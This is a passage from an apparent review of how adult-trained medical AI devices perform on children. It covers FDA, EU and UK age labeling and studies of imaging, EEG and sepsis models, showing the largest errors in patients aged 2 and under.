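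TechCare Trauma, another fracture detector, has substantial evidence from children. Innolitics' *TechCare Trauma*, a digest of the device's FDA summary, reports that the company developed the model on 95,266 images from patients aged 0 to 102 (average 53) and tested it on 4,109 X-rays from adults and 2,872 from children. The AUROC was 0.962 in both groups, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.957 to 0.967 for adults and 0.955 to 0.969 for children. Innolitics adds that the test images came from US patients at hospitals that had not supplied training data, and that pediatric radiologists determined the correct answers for the children's X-rays.

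This is much better evidence than an "all ages" label. The separate results for children show that good performance in adults didn't hide poor performance in children, and testing at new hospitals makes this an external validation. But the company's figures combine all children, so a hospital that treats toddlers can't rule out a weakness at age 2 hidden by good results in teenagers, as happened with the ECG model of O'Sullivan and colleagues. Equal AUROCs also don't guarantee equal sensitivity at the software's operating point.

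A regulator can clear a device for children even if it performs worse on them than on adults. Rayvolve is a fracture detector whose maker retrained it and extended its indications to patients aged 2 and over. In Innolitics' digest, its AUROC was 0.940 on 3,016 X-rays from children and 0.988 in adults. This means the model scored a random healthy image above a random image with a fracture about 6% of the time in children and 1.2% of the time in adults. The two test sets may have differed in difficulty, so age may not explain the whole gap. The device could still be useful, since 24 clinicians improved their own AUROC from 0.846 to 0.893 with its help in a study of 186 cases.

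In September 2026, the FDA cleared BoneXpert, which estimates the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, for ages 2 to 21. Imaging Technology News' *Pediatric Bone Imaging Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026), which carries the maker's announcement, describes a study of 1,285 images from five US sites. Four pediatric radiologists read each image. The company compared the software and one radiologist with the average of the other three radiologists' readings. The software's typical error (root mean square) was 0.55 years, compared with 0.76 for the radiologist. The software was off by 1.5 years or more in 1.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the radiologist.

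The study supports the device's use in children as a whole, and the comparison with a radiologist shows what size of error is normal in practice, but the announcement gives no results by age. The 1.7% error rate amounts to about 22 of the 1,285 images. If most of those were from 2- and 3-year-olds, the software could be unreliable for toddlers and still have a low overall error rate. Readers can check the FDA summary for a breakdown by age. BoneXpert withholds its result when an image falls outside its valid scope, which offers some protection against misuse.

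Grand Challenge, a catalog of AI products that relies on information from vendors, lists a minimum patient age of 2 for Rayvolve, for BoneXpert, and for BoneView's use on images of the limbs. Clearance "for children" may therefore exclude infants, whose bodies differ most from adults'.

### What the FDA's draft guidance would change

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 would make age much easier to check, but it is not yet final. The FDA's list *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* gave it second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the list published on October 1, 2026 moved it to the top tier. The FDA therefore aims to finish it by the end of September 2027.

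The draft makes several recommendations about age:

- The test data should represent the patients for whom the company intends the device.
- The label should describe the demographics of the patients whose data the company used to develop the model.
- The label should give performance for important subgroups, generally including age groups, with confidence intervals.
- If users can choose among several operating points, subgroup results should be available for each one.
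- A company without demographic data should explain why, and how it has controlled the resulting risks.

These recommendations would answer most of the questions that current indications leave open, for older adults as well as children. But FDA guidance isn't binding, even when final, and companies can take another approach that meets the legal requirements. The sections on labeling and testing also don't prescribe age bands, so a company could report one result for everyone under 22 and another for everyone else.

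The draft also allows small subgroups. A company needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result only if it makes a specific performance claim about the subgroup. Otherwise, it should include "reasonable numbers". If a test included 20 children with a disease and the model detected it in 18, its sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 97%. A hospital should check the interval before relying on such a result.

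Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device center, said that companies must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in those patients (MedTech Dive, April 2026). Brewster's team found 22 devices indicated for children but tested only on adults, and these don't appear to meet that standard. The FDA may have had reasons to accept adult data for some of them, but those reasons are hard to find in the public documents.

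### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law is somewhat more explicit than US law about which patients a device is for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the instructions for use to specify the patient target group, as appropriate, along with the indications and contraindications, but it does not require an age range in years. An independent organization called a notified body must review most AI software before companies can apply the CE mark and sell it in the EU. The evidence is often harder to find than in the United States, because the regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices. A hospital will usually have to ask the company for its clinical evaluation.

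Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to harm people under 18 or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. It doesn't mention older adults, although they could fall under "other vulnerable groups". Medical AI that needs a notified body's review counts as high-risk. Other articles require training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough, and instructions that describe performance for specific groups where appropriate. None of these articles requires a company to test an adult device on children or to print an age limit.

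Under the Act's original text, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. The next month, it proposed changing device law so that the high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Hospitals should check the current law before assuming that a company must meet these duties.

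The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law, govern devices. Great Britain still accepts many devices with a CE mark, so a British hospital can often start with the same instructions for use as an EU hospital. The American counts are hard to repeat for Europe. Zapotoczny and colleagues limited their study to the United States because they knew of no comparable database elsewhere.

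### Should age labels be mandatory?

Zapotoczny's team wants the FDA to record ages in a standard, searchable format. It also wants companies that claim "all ages" to report performance in children or give a strong reason for not doing so. The reason is that clinicians can't judge whether a device suits a child if its label doesn't mention children.

Policywise's *Beyond the label*, by two physicians and a researcher who lead a consortium that supports makers of children's devices, agrees that labels should be clearer but warns that a mandate could backfire. Testing a device on children is expensive and the market is small, so a company that has to declare whether its device is for children may avoid the expense by labeling it "not indicated for pediatric use". Children would then be explicitly excluded rather than overlooked. The piece argues that any mandate should come with support, such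 as simpler validation, smaller samples, acceptance of data from routine care, and financial incentives like those for rare-disease drugs.

The authors also suggest that the FDA's review process penalizes companies that seek approval for children. Devices with specific ages for children took a median of 162 days to review, compared with 134 for other devices. But the data only weakly support a penalty specific to children. Devices with specific indications for adults took 158 days, while those with general "all ages" wording took 107. Specialty may also explain part of the difference, because neurology devices take longer to review than radiology devices and made up 31% of the devices with specific ages for children but less than 4% of the whole list. A more likely explanation is that the FDA scrutinizes any precise claim about patients more closely, or that devices with precise claims are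 more complex. Either way, companies currently have little reason to make precise claims about which patients their devices are for.

The worry about exclusion is still plausible because testing costs money, even if review takes no longer. An exclusion could also harm patients, for instance if a hospital or insurer stopped allowing off-label use that had been helping children. But a clinician learns more from "not indicated for pediatric use" than from no statement, and adding those words doesn't remove any existing evidence about children. Drug policy is a useful precedent because Congress both required studies in children and rewarded companies for doing them.

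Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring companies to report the ages of the patients they tested, separately from the ages for which they seek clearance. A table with the number of test patients in each age band would take little work, since companies should already have the data. Because the table would record who was tested, a company could not avoid it by adding an exclusion to the label. It would also cover patients over 80, whom the debate about children's labels leaves out.

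### How to read an indications statement

An indications statement usually combines several conditions, including the patient's age. For example, the FDA's file on EFAI BoneSuite, another program that estimates bone age, lists the patients' ages as "between 2 to 16 years old". The software analyzes left-hand X-rays, taken from back to front, to help pediatric radiologists.

For a 9-year-old with such an X-ray, the use is within the indications if a pediatric radiologist makes the assessment. For an 18-month-old, it is off-label. The wording doesn't make clear whether a patient aged 16 years and 8 months is covered, because the range could end on the 16th birthday or the day before the 17th. The hospital should ask the company and write the answer into its rules. The statement also doesn't show whether the software is equally accurate throughout the range, or how many 2-year-olds the company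 tested it on.

The table applies the same reading to other common wordings.

| Wording | What it establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| No age given | The device's function and, usually, the condition or type of scan | That the FDA reviewed evidence for children or the very old |
| "Adult patients" | Use in a young child is off-label | Whether adulthood starts at 18 or 22, or whether the tests included anyone over 65 |
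| "18 years and older" | Use in anyone under 18 is off-label; use in a 95-year-old is not | That the company tested people in their eighties or nineties |
| "All ages" or "adult and pediatric patients" | Use in children is within the indications | That the company tested any children, or that "pediatric" means under 18 in its test data |
| "2 years and older" | Use in infants is off-label | That the device works as well at 2 as at 12 or 40 |
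| "2 to 16 years old" | Both a lower and an upper limit | Equal accuracy across the range |
| "12 kg or more" | A minimum size, which may matter more than age for some devices | The ages of the test patients |

A clearance that states no age range and one that says "all ages" have different legal meanings, but a clinician can't learn from either how many patients near their own patient's age were in the test data. The next step is to look for that number in the public summary. If the summary gives only an average age or no age information, the hospital should ask the company for the number.

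## What happens when adult imaging models read children's scans

Adult-trained imaging models usually perform worse on children than on adults, and they do worst on children aged 2 and under. The broadest evidence comes from *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a scoping review that Lene Laborie and colleagues published in February 2026. It covers 20 studies in which researchers ran adult models on children's scans without retraining them, and all but two reported worse results in children. The losses range from a percentage point or two in some teenagers to near-total failure in some infants, so an average would be a poor predictor of any particular model's loss.

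### What the scoping review found

Laborie's team screened 5,642 abstracts from January 2014 to June 2025. A study qualified if it applied a model designed for adults, without further training, to patients under 21 and reported numerical results. Twenty studies qualified, and half of them tested commercial products.

The scoping review concludes that detection tasks suffered most, because sensitivity for lung nodules fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children. This ranking is shaky because it depends on three papers about lung nodules, two of which used scans from the same 30 teenagers. Some models that outline organs did even worse, including one with Dice scores of 0.07 to 0.65 at ages 0 to 2, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 in adults.

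The evidence also comes from fewer children than the number of studies implies. The review counts 16 separate groups of patients, but its tables suggest the number is closer to 13 because some studies overlap. Two pneumonia studies used the same 5,856 X-rays from Guangzhou, two organ-outlining studies drew on the same public CT collection, and two lung-outlining studies appear to share 161 X-rays. Half of the 16 groups came from a single hospital. All of the studies analyzed existing scans, so none measured whether a model's errors harmed a child.

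The comparisons with adults are weaker still. More than half of the studies took their adult figures from another paper or from the vendor, or gave none. Comparing against outside figures mixes the effect of age with differences in scanners, severity of illness and how experts decided the right answers. Most models also lose some accuracy when used at a new hospital, as the review notes. The 20 studies are therefore good evidence that a model's adult results don't carry over to children, but they seldom show how much of the loss is due to age.

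*How are adult-trained radiology AI models faring in pediatrics?* (Carey, 2025) describes a separate review that reached a similar conclusion. Rachel Ivy and colleagues at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital searched more than 2,000 articles and found 15 that qualified. Only two models, both for outlining organs on CT, performed about equally well in children and adults. The two reviews searched much of the same literature, so their agreement adds little new evidence.

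Neither account describes a test of triage software, which moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. Laborie's team searched for such a test and found none. The American College of Radiology warned in 2022 that triage tools trained on adults could push important findings in children down the queue and delay their care.

### The enlarged-heart experiment

Hua and Erdman's team found the clearest evidence that age itself causes errors by testing models for cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart. Radiologists often judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. According to *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022), a normal ratio is below 50% in adults and below 60% in newborns. A ratio of 55% is therefore normal in a newborn but abnormal in an adult.

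*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes the experiment, which had five steps:

1. The team trained a separate model on each of four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays, one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States. All four models had the same design.
2. They set each model's operating point on other X-rays from the same collection, choosing the value that maximized the Youden index.
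3. They ran the models on healthy children aged 0 to 10 from VinDr-PCXR, the Vietnamese collection, and on healthy adults whose X-rays they had held back from training. Every flag was therefore a false alarm.
4. They put the four models' false-alarm rates on a common scale and compared them with the children's ages.
5. They repeated the test after histogram matching, which adjusts an image's range of brightness to match that of other images.

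Among the children, the false-alarm rate rose steadily as age fell (correlation −0.93), whichever collection the team had used for training. Among the healthy adults, the rate showed no consistent trend with age. According to a summary of *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* on Microsoft's research blog, the error rate was as high as 50% at ages 0 to 1. AuntMinnie reports that in the final version of the study, the rate was again highest in children under 2 and declined steadily with age.

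Matching the contrast did not solve the problem, so the models were probably not just reacting to paler or darker images. Differences between hospitals can't explain the trend either, because all the children's X-rays came from one hospital. The most likely cause is anatomy, since young children's hearts take up more of the chest. Babies also can't hold a deep breath for the X-ray, and partly filled lungs may make the heart look even larger. In either case, the models had learned an adult limit for heart size that does not suit infants.

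A false-alarm rate of 50% would make such a model useless for infants. If 10 of 1,000 infants had enlarged hearts and the model found all of them, it would also flag 495 of the 990 healthy infants. Only 10 of its 505 flags, or about 2%, would be correct.

The correlation of −0.93 shows that the false-alarm rate falls consistently with age, but not how steeply. The experiment included only healthy children, so the models' sensitivity at each age is unknown. Raising the operating point would reduce false alarms, but these data don't show how many enlarged hearts the models would then miss.

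### Commercial chest X-ray software

Shin's team tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which hospitals already use and which its maker intended for patients aged 19 and over. The software looks for eight abnormalities, including pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). It flags any that score above 15%. The team ran it on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or under at a hospital in South Korea, and a pediatric radiologist provided the correct answers.

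| X-rays and findings included | Number of X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, all findings | 2,273 | 67.2% | 91.1% | 57.7% | 87.5% |
| All ages, without cardiomegaly | 2,273 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 65.8% | 89.5% |
| Ages 3 to 18, without cardiomegaly | 1,514 | 86.4% | 97.9% | 79.7% | 96.9% |

The software's overall accuracy was 87.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 84.7%, because 1,926 of the X-rays were normal. Sensitivity is more informative, and the software missed about a third of the abnormal X-rays.

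The accuracy in the last row of the table is close to the maker's figure of 97–99% for adults. Ignoring cardiomegaly raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, and then excluding children aged 2 and under, who accounted for a third of the X-rays, raised it by another 7.4. With cardiomegaly ignored, the software was wrong on about a quarter of the X-rays from children aged 2 and under, compared with about 3% of the rest.

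Shin and colleagues show two typical mistakes. The software reported cardiomegaly in a 3-month-old boy whose cardiothoracic ratio was 50%, which is normal for his age. In a 4-month-old girl, it mistook the thymus for consolidation and a nodule, with a score of 88%. The thymus is a gland in the upper chest that is large in infants and shrinks later, so adult training images would seldom show a prominent one.

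Results also varied by finding. The software detected 66 of 67 cases of pneumothorax but only 64% of the 238 cases of consolidation. It detected 18 of 20 enlarged hearts, but fewer than one in eight of the hearts it flagged as enlarged actually were. However, a larger study by the same team found that the software missed half of the pneumothorax cases in the youngest children.

These results may be too favorable, because the radiologist saw the software's output before deciding on the correct answers. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, avoided this problem by having a radiologist read the X-rays separately from the software. They tested a later version of the same product on 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a German hospital. They excluded children under 2 because their anatomy and diseases differ, and patients over 14 because the product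 was already approved for them in Europe. At least one author is affiliated with Lunit, but according to the paper, the company took no part in the study's design or analysis.

The AUROC was 0.94. At the adult operating point, sensitivity was 87.5% and specificity 82.3%, and 175 of the 309 flagged X-rays (56.6%) had a relevant abnormality. The software was less reliable for the younger children:

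| | Ages 2 to 6 | Ages 7 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 509 | 449 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Specificity | 74.0% | 90.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 57.0% | 56.8% |

Healthy children aged 2 to 6 were nearly three times as likely to get a false alarm as healthy older children. Positive predictive value was almost identical in the two groups only because illness was more common among the younger children, at about 28% compared with 13%. At a hospital where illness is equally common in both groups, flags on younger children would be wrong more often than flags on older children.

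Agarwal's team also calculated that the best operating point for these children would have been 44.5 instead of 15. This change increased specificity to 92.4% but reduced sensitivity to 80.0%. The team chose and tested the new value on the same children, so it would probably perform less well on a new group.

The two studies found different specificities in older children. Shin's team found 97.9% at ages 3 to 18, with cardiomegaly excluded. Agarwal and colleagues found 84.8% at ages 2 to 14, counting only abnormalities of the lungs and the space around them. The gap may be partly because Agarwal's team included 2-year-olds and the two studies' patients had different illnesses. But the German figure is safer to rely on, because the software's output could not have influenced the radiologist's first reading.

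Models trained on adults can mislabel childhood diseases that are absent from their training data. In a 10-year-old with Ewing sarcoma (a bone cancer) of the rib, the software marked the right place but labeled it consolidation, fibrosis and a nodule. That mark could still help a radiologist checking the image, but an automatic report would give the wrong diagnosis. Tuberculosis looks different in children than in adults. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* (2026) cites an adult-trained system that detected only 19% of childhood cases on chest X-rays.

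### Research models for pneumonia and other chest diseases

Researchers have also trained their own models on adults and tested them on children. In *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics* (2024), Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues trained and tested a pneumonia model on 46,947 adult chest X-rays from three public collections. To stop it from relying on irrelevant details, they discarded poor-quality images, had trained readers recheck the labels and hid everything outside the chest. The model's AUROC was 0.95 in adults and 0.82 in the 5,856 X-rays of children aged 1 to 5 from Guangzhou.

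The paper's title is too optimistic. The model's accuracy in children was 75%, but 73% of the images showed pneumonia, so a program that always answered "pneumonia" would have been right almost as often. The model's AUROC of 0.82 does show that it could partly distinguish sick from healthy children, and a better operating point might have made more use of that ability. A different adult-trained model in the scoping review had an AUROC of 0.74 on the same images. Models trained on children had scored 0.91 to 0.99, though the comparison unfairly favors them if their training images came from the same hospital.

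Age is not the only possible reason for the drop. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues took their adult test images from the same three collections as the training images, but the children's images came from a new hospital in another country, and that change could also have lowered the score.

Foundation models might perform better on children's scans because developers train them on far more varied images. *From Adults to Children*, published in October 2026, tested this with six foundation models and two older networks. Sara Inácio and colleagues adapted all eight to chest X-rays using only adult images from VinDr-CXR. They then tested the models on other adults from that collection and on children from VinDr-PCXR, which they call PediCXR. The models had to recognize pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumors, other diseases and normal X-rays, and the team averaged the AUROC over these five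 categories.

The team adapted the models in three ways, two of which appear in the table. In the lighter version, they kept the existing model fixed and trained only a final layer. In the fullest, they retrained the whole model.

| Model | Adults, final layer only | Children, final layer only | Adults, whole model | Children, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (chest X-rays) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
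| MedCLIP (medical images and text) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| BiomedCLIP (biomedical images and text) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 (general images) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| CLIP (general images and text) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| BioViL-T (radiology images and text) | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 (older network) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (older network) | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

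Every model did worse on children than on adults. The paper's main result, a fall in AUROC from about 0.92 in adults to 0.78 in children, covers only the strongest models. Across all eight models, the average AUROC in children was 0.61 with only the final layer trained and 0.69 with full retraining. BioViL-T scored 0.39, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Pretraining on chest X-rays may help models read children's scans, even if most of the X-rays come from adults. RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on chest X-rays, has the same architecture and size as DINOv2. With only the final layer trained, RAD-DINO scored 0.79 in children and DINOv2 scored 0.57. But the two models differed in training method and amount of data, so the X-rays may not explain the gap. BioViL-T was also pretrained on radiology images, yet it had the largest drop.

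The benchmark can't show how much of the drop is due to age, because the adult and child images came from different collections, with different equipment and labeling. Three radiologists labeled each adult training image, and a finding counted if any of them reported it, while a single radiologist labeled each child's image. The "other diseases" category may also differ in meaning, because it covers whatever is left over from six labels in adults and from 15 in children. Some findings were so rare in the children that their AUROCs are unreliable, yet they count as much in the average as the common ones. The results are most useful for comparing the eight models, since all were tested on the same images.

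### Lung nodules on CT

Lung nodules are small spots that can be harmless or cancerous. Doctors look for them in children with cancer because the disease often spreads to the lungs. *Pediatric pulmonary nodules*, a 2025 review, found no nodule detector trained on children, so all the available tests are of tools built for adults.

The most informative test, by Russell Hardie and colleagues, compared two detectors on adults and on 59 children aged 4 to 17. FlyerScan uses hand-chosen features, and MONAI uses deep learning. With each detector set to allow two false alarms per scan, FlyerScan's sensitivity fell from 83.9% in adults to 68.4% in children, and MONAI's fell from 95.5% to 53.1%.

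The children's nodules had an average diameter of 5.4 mm, compared with 11 mm in adults. A nodule half as wide has about an eighth of the volume, appears on fewer slices of the scan and is easier to confuse with a blood vessel. But neither review that describes the study gives results for children and adults with nodules of the same size. Size alone can't fully explain the drop in performance, because the two detectors read the same scans and one lost almost three times as many percentage points as the other. The deep learning detector may have been worse at finding small nodules, or other features of children's lungs may have led it to make more errors.

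A test of Siemens's Syngo.CT Lung CAD gives a better idea of how much nodule size matters. Health Imaging reports that researchers at Texas Children's Hospital ran this commercial detector on 30 chest CTs from patients aged 12 to 18. The scans contained 109 nodules. The researchers also recalculated the software's sensitivity after excluding nodules too small for its intended use.

| Thickness of CT slices | All nodules | Without the smallest nodules |
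|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 39% | 68% |
| 3 mm | 26% | 49% |

Published sensitivities in adults range from 68% to 100%. Excluding small nodules closed about half to all of the gap between children and adults on the thinner slices, depending on the adult figure used, and about a third to a half of it on the thicker slices. Nodule size is therefore probably a major cause of the lower sensitivity in children, but these estimates are rough because the adult figures come from other studies with different nodules.

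Other evidence suggests that detection depends on nodule size. Samim, Littooij and colleagues (2017), in *Frequency and characteristics of pulmonary nodules in children at computed tomography*, noted that such software had proved helpful in children only for nodules of at least 4 mm. Shin's team found that the Lunit software detected 15 of 16 nodules on ordinary chest X-rays, which rarely show soft nodules of 1 cm or less.

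The drop in performance matters for a child with cancer even if nodule size explains it. *Pediatric pulmonary nodules* notes that even nodules under 3 mm may be metastases and can change a child's treatment. A detector that works well only on larger nodules misses some of the nodules doctors most need to find.

Lower radiation doses may also make detection harder. The Texas team simulated doses down to a quarter of the original and found no significant change, with sensitivity between 24% and 27% throughout. However, the detector already missed about three quarters of nodules at the original dose, so its sensitivity had little room to fall, and 30 patients are too few to reveal a small effect. Hardie's team later compared standard-dose and low-dose scans of 73 patients with an average age of 14.7. According to HealthDay's *Sensitivity Reduced on Low-Dose Pediatric CT Scans for Small Lung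 Nodules* (2024), two detectors found fewer nodules on the low-dose scans, and the loss was larger for nodules under 5 mm. The second study is more convincing because its low-dose scans were real rather than simulated.

### Vertebral fractures

Children with fragile bones can fracture vertebrae without a serious injury. SpineAnalyzer and AVERT, two programs designed for adults, help clinicians find these fractures. Each program marks points around a vertebra (6 in SpineAnalyzer, 33 in AVERT), compares the vertebra's height at different places, and reports a fracture if one part is too short. Fawzi Alqahtani and colleagues tested the programs on children in three studies. The figures below come from the scoping review, which gives no specificity for the 2019 study. DXA is a low-dose X-ray scan used mainly to measure bone density.

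| Year | Program | Type of scan | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | SpineAnalyzer | X-ray | 18% | 97% |
| 2019 | SpineAnalyzer | X-ray and DXA | 26–31% | – |
| 2019 | AVERT | X-ray and DXA | 36–41% | – |
| 2020 | AVERT | DXA | 80% | 90% |

Published sensitivities for SpineAnalyzer in adults reach 94% to 98%. The most likely reason it did poorly in children is that growing vertebrae are normally wedged, which is hard to tell from a mild fracture. The upper spine, where children often have fractures, was also hard to see on many scans.

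The scoping review's figures show that missed fractures were proportionally a larger problem than false alarms, although its discussion emphasizes false alarms. In 2017, SpineAnalyzer missed 82% of fractures but wrongly flagged only 3% of normal vertebrae. False alarms can still be numerous because most vertebrae are normal. At AVERT's 2020 specificity of 90%, a child with 10 normal vertebrae would have one false alarm on average.

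AVERT's sensitivity was twice as high in the 2020 study as in the 2019 study, and the review does not explain why. The studies used different methods to decide which vertebrae had fractures, and their patients differed. In 2020, 90% of the patients had osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, and may have had more severe fractures. AVERT was less sensitive to mild fractures, finding only 46% of them in 2020, so the 80% figure shouldn't reassure a clinic that wants to catch fractures early.

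### Where adult models held up

Thyroid ultrasound is one of the two exceptions in the scoping review. Eun Ju Ha and colleagues (2025) tested AI-Thyroid, a commercial program that estimates whether a thyroid nodule is cancerous, on 128 patients under 18 in South Korea and the United States. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, close to the 0.92 to 0.94 found in earlier studies of adults. It was similar in both countries, even though 41.0% of the nodules were cancerous in one group and 17.8% in the other. This makes it less likely that the result was due to chance at one hospital.

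A different thyroid model, from Duke University, did less well when Jichen Yang and colleagues (2023) tested it on 139 patients aged 21 or under. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, about the same as in adults, but its specificity was 36.1%, compared with 52% in adults. It wrongly flagged 53 of the 83 harmless nodules, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies. Radiologists had a lower sensitivity, averaging 58.3%, but a higher specificity of 79.9%. With so few harmless nodules, the 95% confidence interval for the model's specificity in children runs from about 27% to 47%. The adult test was smaller overall, with 99 harmless and cancerous nodules combined, so part of the difference could be chance.

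The two studies suggest that some thyroid models transfer well to teenagers. They provide little information about younger children, because the average age was 15.5 in Ha's study and the median was 17.5 in Yang's. A plausible reason for Ha's good result is that a nodule's texture and edges help show whether it is cancerous, and these may change less with age than an organ's size or position.

The other exception is a radiotherapy planning program that outlines 16 structures in the head and neck. Linda Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it on 137 CT scans, 42 of them from 26 children aged 1 to 17. They found no significant difference between children and adults for any structure. The patient's position mattered far more than age. With patients lying face up in a standard position, 13 of the 16 outlines were good enough for clinical use. When patients lay face down or with their heads turned,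 some Dice scores fell to between 0 and 0.1 in both children and adults.

This result makes anatomical sense because a young child's head is closer to adult size than the rest of the body is. But the team excluded cases in which the program failed to locate the structures at all. If such failures were more common in children, the comparison would not have shown it. The study also had only 26 children across a 17-year age range, so it had little chance of detecting a problem in toddlers.

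The review could have counted SLANT, an adult-trained program that divides a brain MRI into regions, as a third exception. Its Dice score was 0.82 in children aged 2 to 4, compared with about 0.72 to 0.76 in adults. The test set contained only about six children, so this is weak evidence that the program works better in children. Retraining on children's scans raised the score to 0.90. A model can therefore score as well in children as in adults and still do much worse than it would after retraining on children's scans.

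### What predicts failure

The best-supported warning sign of model error is a patient aged 2 or under. The scoping review cites five studies as evidence, but they appear to draw on only three sets of patients: those at Shin's hospital, those in the shared lung X-rays and those in a collection of CT scans. The cardiomegaly experiment adds a fourth. Four sets are not many, but they cover different tasks and two types of scan, and all show the largest errors in the youngest children.

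False cardiomegaly alarms kept declining up to age 10, and Agarwal's team found far more false alarms at ages 2 to 6 than at 7 to 14, so these studies give no reason to think a model becomes safe at age 3. The original studies also grouped ages differently, with some counting children up to their second birthday and others up to their third.

Small targets are another warning sign, both in the lungs and elsewhere. In one study, an adult-trained program for outlining organs on CT lost the most accuracy on the adrenal glands, which are small even in adults. The Dice score exaggerates losses in small structures, so missed nodules are more direct evidence, because a detector either finds a nodule or doesn't. A hospital should compare the size of what it wants to find with the smallest target the developer tested.

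The last warning sign is a finding that depends on adult proportions, such as the width of the heart or the height of a vertebra. A radiologist can identify these findings in advance by checking whether the normal limit differs for children. If it does, training a model on more adults would only reinforce the wrong limit.

A high score in adults is a poor guide to performance in children. In the foundation-model benchmark, BioViL-T beat both older networks in adults when the team trained only the final layer, but it came last in children. Of Hardie's two nodule detectors, MONAI did better in adults, but it found only about half of the children's nodules, while FlyerScan found about two thirds.

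## What happens when adult models read children's signals and records

Adult-trained models have had mixed results on children's heart and brain signals. Recent heart-ultrasound models lose little accuracy, but a 2020 seizure detector lost 4 to 14 AUROC points. For sepsis and diagnostic histories, the main evidence comes from models trained on children, at least one of which performed worse in practice than its vendor had reported.

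### How a normal reading can mislead an adult model

A scan usually contains clues to the patient's age, such as chest size or the growth plates in the bones, but a model given a single measurement also needs the patient's age. Even that isn't enough if every training patient was an adult. Many health-record models are built from decision trees, which split patients at values found in the training data. A tree trained on people aged 18 to 90 has no age split below 18, so it treats a 2-year-old like an 18-year-old. A regression formula instead extends the adult trend to ages where no one has checked it.

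The 1992 adult definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for example, uses fixed limits. Under this definition, a patient with an infection has sepsis if at least two of four signs are present: a heart rate above 90, a breathing rate above 20, an abnormal temperature and an abnormal white blood cell count. Sepanski and colleagues found median heart rates above 90 at 6 months, 2 years and 8 years, so more than half of the children at those ages would exceed the heart rate limit, although all of them were well enough to go home.

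Breathing rates cause the same problem. *Development and validation of an early warning tool for sepsis and decompensation* (Ehwerhemuepha, Heyming and colleagues, 2021) reports averages for 268,770 visits to a California children's emergency department by patients without severe sepsis. The average age was 6, heart rate 118 and breathing rate 26. A child with those readings already has two of the four signs, so an ordinary cold would be enough to meet the adult definition. Children with severe sepsis had an average heart rate of 142, which is normal for a 6-month-old but worrying in a teenager.

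Models that apply adult limits can also miss illness in children. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, depends partly on muscle mass, so a healthy infant may have a level of 0.3 mg/dL, while the upper limit for adults is about 1.2. If the infant's level triples to 0.9, the kidneys are severely injured, but a model that learned the adult range would classify the result as normal.

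### Seizure detection from brain waves

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The main resting rhythm speeds up from about 4 cycles per second at 4 months to 8 or more by about age 3. A rhythm that is normal in an awake infant can therefore be a sign of brain dysfunction in an awake adult.

In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested how well seizure detectors transfer between age groups. They trained one detector on recordings from Stanford's children's hospital and another, with the same design, on recordings from its adult hospital, then tested each on the other age group. They did this with 12-second clips, for fast detection, and again with 60-second clips, which give the model more context.

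| Model and test patients | 12-second clips | 60-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Child model on children | AUROC 0.91 | AUROC 0.93 |
| Adult model on adults | AUROC 0.82 | AUROC 0.94 |
| Adult model on children | 4 points lower | 14 points lower |
| Child model on adults | 26 points lower | 7 points lower |

One point is 0.01 AUROC. Saab and colleagues appear to measure each loss against a model trained on the same age group as the test patients.

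The size of the loss depended on the length of the clip and on whether the model was trained on adults and tested on children or the reverse. One likely reason is that the two groups tend to have different seizures. Saab and colleagues suggest that children more often have generalized seizures, which involve the whole brain and are easy to recognize in a few seconds, while adults more often have seizures that start in one area and develop slowly. A model trained on children to detect sudden, widespread activity could miss the start of an adult seizure in a 12-second clip. This doesn't explain why the adult model did worse on children with the longer clips.

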